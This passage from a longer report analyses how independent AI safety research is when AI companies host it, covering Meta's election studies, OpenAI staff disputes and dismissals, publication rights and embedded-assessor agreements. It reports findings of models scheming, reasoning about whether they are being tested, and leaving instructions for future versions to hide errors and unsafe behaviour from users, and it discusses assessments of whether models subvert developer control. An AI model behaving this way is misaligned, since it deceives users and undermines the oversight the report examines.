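| Visiting fellow | The host pays her for a few months and may offer her a job | The host pays for computing, but may give no internal data | Covers any internal material she uses | Depends on the fellowship |
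| Academic collaborator | Her university employs her | The host holds the data | Usually covers privacy and confidentiality | Her contract may give her the final say |
| Embedded assessor | An evaluator employs her, but the host may be able to reject her | The host grants access within an agreed scope | Covers security and trade secrets | She writes the conclusions, but the host may remove evidence |

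### Meta's 2020 election studies

Companies can formally grant academic collaborators a lot of freedom. The best-documented attempt to do this is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Together they ran experiments on consenting users, which no outsider could have done alone.

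*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Meta's algorithm would have chosen. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

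The project had three main safeguards. The academics took no pay or research funding from Meta, although the company covered the costs of the studies. They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before they saw the results, which made it hard to drop a measure later because its results were unwelcome. The lead academics also had the final say on the text. Meta could check drafts for privacy and legal problems but could not veto a conclusion.

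Meta kept control of the raw data. Its employees processed the data and gave the academics versions that did not identify users. Meta had also chosen the two academics who led the team.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He found the research rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". The academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how the platforms worked, so they could miss an important question without knowing it.

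A dispute in 2024 concerned an experiment in which academics compared Facebook's chronological feed with its ordinary one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around that year's US election, Meta had introduced emergency measures to reduce misinformation in the news feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated that views of untrustworthy news fell by at least 24% after the changes. For roughly half of the experiment, the academics were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a version of the ordinary feed that showed less misinformation than usual. A reader could easily conclude from the results that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than it does.

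Guess and his co-authors stood by their results, which describe how the two feeds compared during those months. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but not of applying its results to other years. Meta had spoken publicly about emergency measures at the time, so this was not a secret attempt to spoil the study, and the changes may well have been good for users.

The three safeguards covered the academics' money, plans and text, so they could not have prevented Meta from changing the system the academics were studying. The same problem could arise in AI safety research if a developer updated a model's filters halfway through an assessment. A contract could require the host company to log every relevant change made during the study and let the researchers publish the log. The company would still write the log, but omitting a relevant change would breach the contract.

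### Disputes over research at OpenAI

Staff researchers have much weaker protection than Meta's academics had. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

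Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI replied that it was integrating the team's work more closely with the rest of its research, and Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

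OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since safety researchers may have more influence when they work alongside the people who build the models. But spreading the work across a company makes it much harder for outsiders to check how much computing goes to safety. The original promise was also so vague that OpenAI could have given the team almost no computing in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise.

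In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues when he left that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the team's work. Most of Wired's sources were anonymous, and a company may change its research priorities for many reasons. Still, one would expect such a shift when a company chooses its researchers' questions, and no outsider could compare the published studies with the ones OpenAI dropped.

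#### The dismissals of October 2026

The most serious dispute was over contact with outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

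Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

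OpenAI rejects this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement by the company's research leaders, who said an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations.

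Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company generally keeps employment matters private, which protects employees as well as itself. The researchers had criticised OpenAI in public before, which is consistent with retaliation but also with the company's claim that it tolerates criticism. Korbak had even written that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

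Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues feared someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases by publishing what staff may tell an authorised evaluator, how they can appeal, and who can approve exceptions.

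Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR. Instead, it signed a new agreement with METR in November, although for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### Unfavourable findings that developers have published

Developers do publish research that makes their models look bad. In 2025 OpenAI published work with Apollo on scheming, in which a model pretends to follow its developers' wishes while pursuing something else. OpenAI has also reported that during training, o3 and later models reasoned more about whether they were being tested, which can make safety tests less reliable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also published a finding that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

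Dismissing all safety research hosted by AI companies would mean discarding some of the best evidence that advanced models deceive people. A company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to have released this evidence. Some of the research also had to be done inside a company, because outside researchers cannot watch a model change during training.

These findings are mostly about how models behave, whereas the disputes were about how the company behaves or how its products affect society. A paper on deceptive models can help a developer recruit researchers, but the developer has less to gain from publishing one that shows managers ignored a warning or a product destroys jobs. The published papers are therefore good evidence that developers tolerate bad news about their models, but much weaker evidence that they tolerate bad news about their own conduct or their products' effects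 on society.

Nobody outside AI companies knows how many unfavourable studies developers have shelved. A public list of evaluations under way would help outsiders find out, as it would at an institute with a firewall, especially if developers had to state within a year whether they had published, abandoned or withheld the results. Titles could stay confidential for a while if they revealed an unreleased product. Exploratory research would fit this system badly because its questions change often, but pre-release evaluations usually have a plan.

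### Who can override each safeguard

Companies have adopted or considered several ways to protect safety researchers from their managers. How much each one helps depends largely on who can override it.

| Safeguard | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Protected budget | Management, unless the money is held outside its control |
| Right to publish after a deadline | Nobody at the company, though it may still remove confidential material |
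| Safety committee | The board it belongs to, within any agreement with regulators |
| Anthropic's trust | A large enough majority of shareholders |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | The legislature, although an employer can still contest a claim |
| Safe harbour for outside testers | The company if it is voluntary, the legislature if it is law |
| Fellowship | The company, when it chooses the next fellows |
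| Safety group modelled on an independent agency | The board |

A protected budget would have to avoid the weakness of the Superalignment promise. Suppose a safety group costs $50 million a year. A $1.25 billion endowment paying out 4% annually would cover that, and managers could not take the money back after an embarrassing paper. But much of the group's work would need the company's newest models and the machines that run them, which the endowment could not buy if managers refused to provide access. The group would therefore also need a guaranteed quantity of internal computing each quarter.

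#### Publication rights

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers at the time. Testers had to submit publications for "review and approval in writing", and both the results of tests on unreleased models and the terms of the contract counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical assessments have passed it. But the published clause doesn't set a deadline for OpenAI to respond or limit its reasons for refusing approval.

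A time limit on company review turns such a veto into a delay. Under a 60-day limit, for example, a researcher could publish on the 61st day unless the company had identified specific confidential details for her to remove. Company lawyers could no longer block a paper by never finishing their review. The limit should be short enough for the research to come out before the decision it informs, because a report published two months after a model's release can't affect that release.

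The company may also need time to fix a fault before attackers learn of it. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which was to allow time for fixes before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers have long accepted such delays, often of about 90 days. A maximum delay is essential here too, because some faults in AI models may have no known fix, and a researcher who had to wait for one might never publish.

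#### Committees and trusts

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a new model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, also advises the British institute's Alignment Project. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) explains that Altman left the committee in 2024, and that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 made the committee's oversight a condition of the company's restructuring. Safety decisions must now come before financial ones. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation but not on the company's board, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.

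The agreements make the committee harder to abolish than an ordinary internal one, but its other three members also sit on OpenAI's board, so most of the people who can stop a release also share responsibility for the business. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could publish an annual count of the releases it reviewed, delayed and stopped without revealing confidential details.

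The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring, sees early signs that the non-profit is not exercising enough oversight. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has yet to test these claims. The case shows that the state that negotiated the safety commitments is willing to take the company to court, which no internal committee can do on the state's behalf.

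Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. The trust is designed to choose a majority of the directors over time, so its members can replace directors who neglect safety rather than only give advice. But a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the trustees would probably learn about a suppressed study only if someone inside the company told them.

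Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that protecting the board is not enough. OpenAI's first board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but within days he had returned and most of the board had left. The company's Safety Advisory Group decided which warnings to send upwards. The chief executive appointed its members, who rotated yearly and had no protection from removal, so the board relied for information on people he controlled.

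Caputo proposes treating safety groups inside AI companies like the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve long terms and are hard for a president to dismiss. The company's board would have to approve appointments, members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work whether or not the company grew. These measures would help most with pressures that a committee never sees, such as a manager moving a persistent researcher to another project.

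It would also slow decisions down, as Caputo acknowledges, and a protected group could be wrong or obstructive. A company's internal rules bind its managers, but the board could still override everything by rewriting them. Caputo therefore thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

#### Whistleblowers, safe harbours and fellowships

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) forbids developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The protection applies if the report concerns a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the Act.

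Those terms would often not cover an employee whose manager shelved an unflattering study. The list of people she may tell also omits outside evaluators such as METR. Lawmakers could add evaluators the company has already authorised, and limit the protection to information relevant to the assessment. In return, developers could reasonably ask that evaluators follow the same security rules as employees.

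Legal safe harbours protect outside researchers who test a company's products. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tries can lose her account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. A company that makes this promise voluntarily can also withdraw it and decide who acted in good faith, so Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent parties, such as universities, vouch for researchers. A safe harbour lets outsiders check some of hosted researchers' claims, but only about models the public can already use.

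Fellowships bring new people into the field and can give them more freedom to criticise the company than a permanent job would. Anthropic's programme, for example, pays fellows to do safety research for several months with guidance from its staff, aiming to publish the results. A fellow's income does not depend on a promotion, and she can often use public models that nobody can withdraw. But many fellows would like a job at the company afterwards, and its staff help choose their topics. A university or charity could select the fellows and assign each a second supervisor with no ties to the company. Anthropic would then supply money and expertise without controlling the whole programme.

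### The embedded-assessor pledges

Embedded assessors are meant to have the access of employees while remaining free to act independently of the company. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The voluntary White House accord later that month also encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but its terms were weaker than what the two men had promised.

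Anthropic's first arrangement for embedded evaluation was with Accenture, which it pays for the work. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's safeguards and whether its models act in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profits about trying out "elements" of embedded evaluation using the non-profits' own funding. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

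On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within the run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement |
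| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Goodfire's work looks more like a technical service than an inspection, which is useful but shouldn't count as independent oversight. The company may also have an unusual conflict of interest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Declining is good evidence that its founders value their independence, but the possibility of a later sale would be worth far more than any assessment fee.

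#### What Apollo may see and say

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will provide code, data, training results and access to intermediate versions of models, within an agreed scope. It may withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

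The same rule applies to Apollo's reports. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. OpenAI can still keep evidence from the public, but readers will know that some is missing. This right is an improvement on the 2025 contract excerpts, under which even the terms were confidential.

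Conversations with employees have tighter limits. Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides which ones it can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore know who an employee with bad news was before she could share it, and after October's dismissals she might well decide not to come forward.

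Suppose 200 people work on a model, five of them know about a serious fault, and the assessors can speak to 20. If the assessors chose the 20 at random, they would have about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chose the 20 and left out those five, even for an innocent reason such as their workload, the chance would be zero. Letting anyone approach the assessors in confidence would help more than adding a few names to the list.

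Apollo also cannot publish something it learned only in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says a monitoring system was off for two weeks, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo has no logs showing it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken memories, but it is fair only if Apollo can get the logs.

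#### Does this meet the pledge?

Assessors do not get the same access as an employee. They cannot read Slack, where staff discuss their work, and their contacts, subjects and time are limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in a quote published by Boise State Public Radio that an employee who had no Slack and could talk only to approved colleagues would hardly feel like an employee. During his last week at OpenAI, Balesni saw evaluators negotiating with the company over small improvements in access, and he wondered why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

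Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team. The article discloses that the outlet's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its criticism. A company needs to keep out people who pose a security risk, but it could do so without choosing its critics if it had to explain each rejection in writing and an outside party could review the explanation.

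OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Slack also contains personal and commercial information unrelated to safety, which is a good reason not to open every internal message to outsiders. Letting a cleared assessor search messages on agreed subjects, with each query logged, might satisfy both sides. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and disputes, which many earlier evaluation contracts seem to have left out.

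thezvi makes a more fundamental criticism, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. All of them study models, training or technical safeguards. They could find that a model behaves deceptively, but they are not set up to find that managers knew about it and released the model anyway. Adding that question would cost little computing power, but it would require access to decisions, meeting records and the employees who disagreed.

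Apollo's access may be too limited to answer even the technical questions. In December, Nightingale researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report could still be useful if it listed what Apollo asked for, what it received and what OpenAI refused to confirm. The next contracts could then start from that list. OpenAI has promised Transluce broader access for its planned return in early 2027, which will be an early opportunity to see whether the company grants more of the access Apollo requested.
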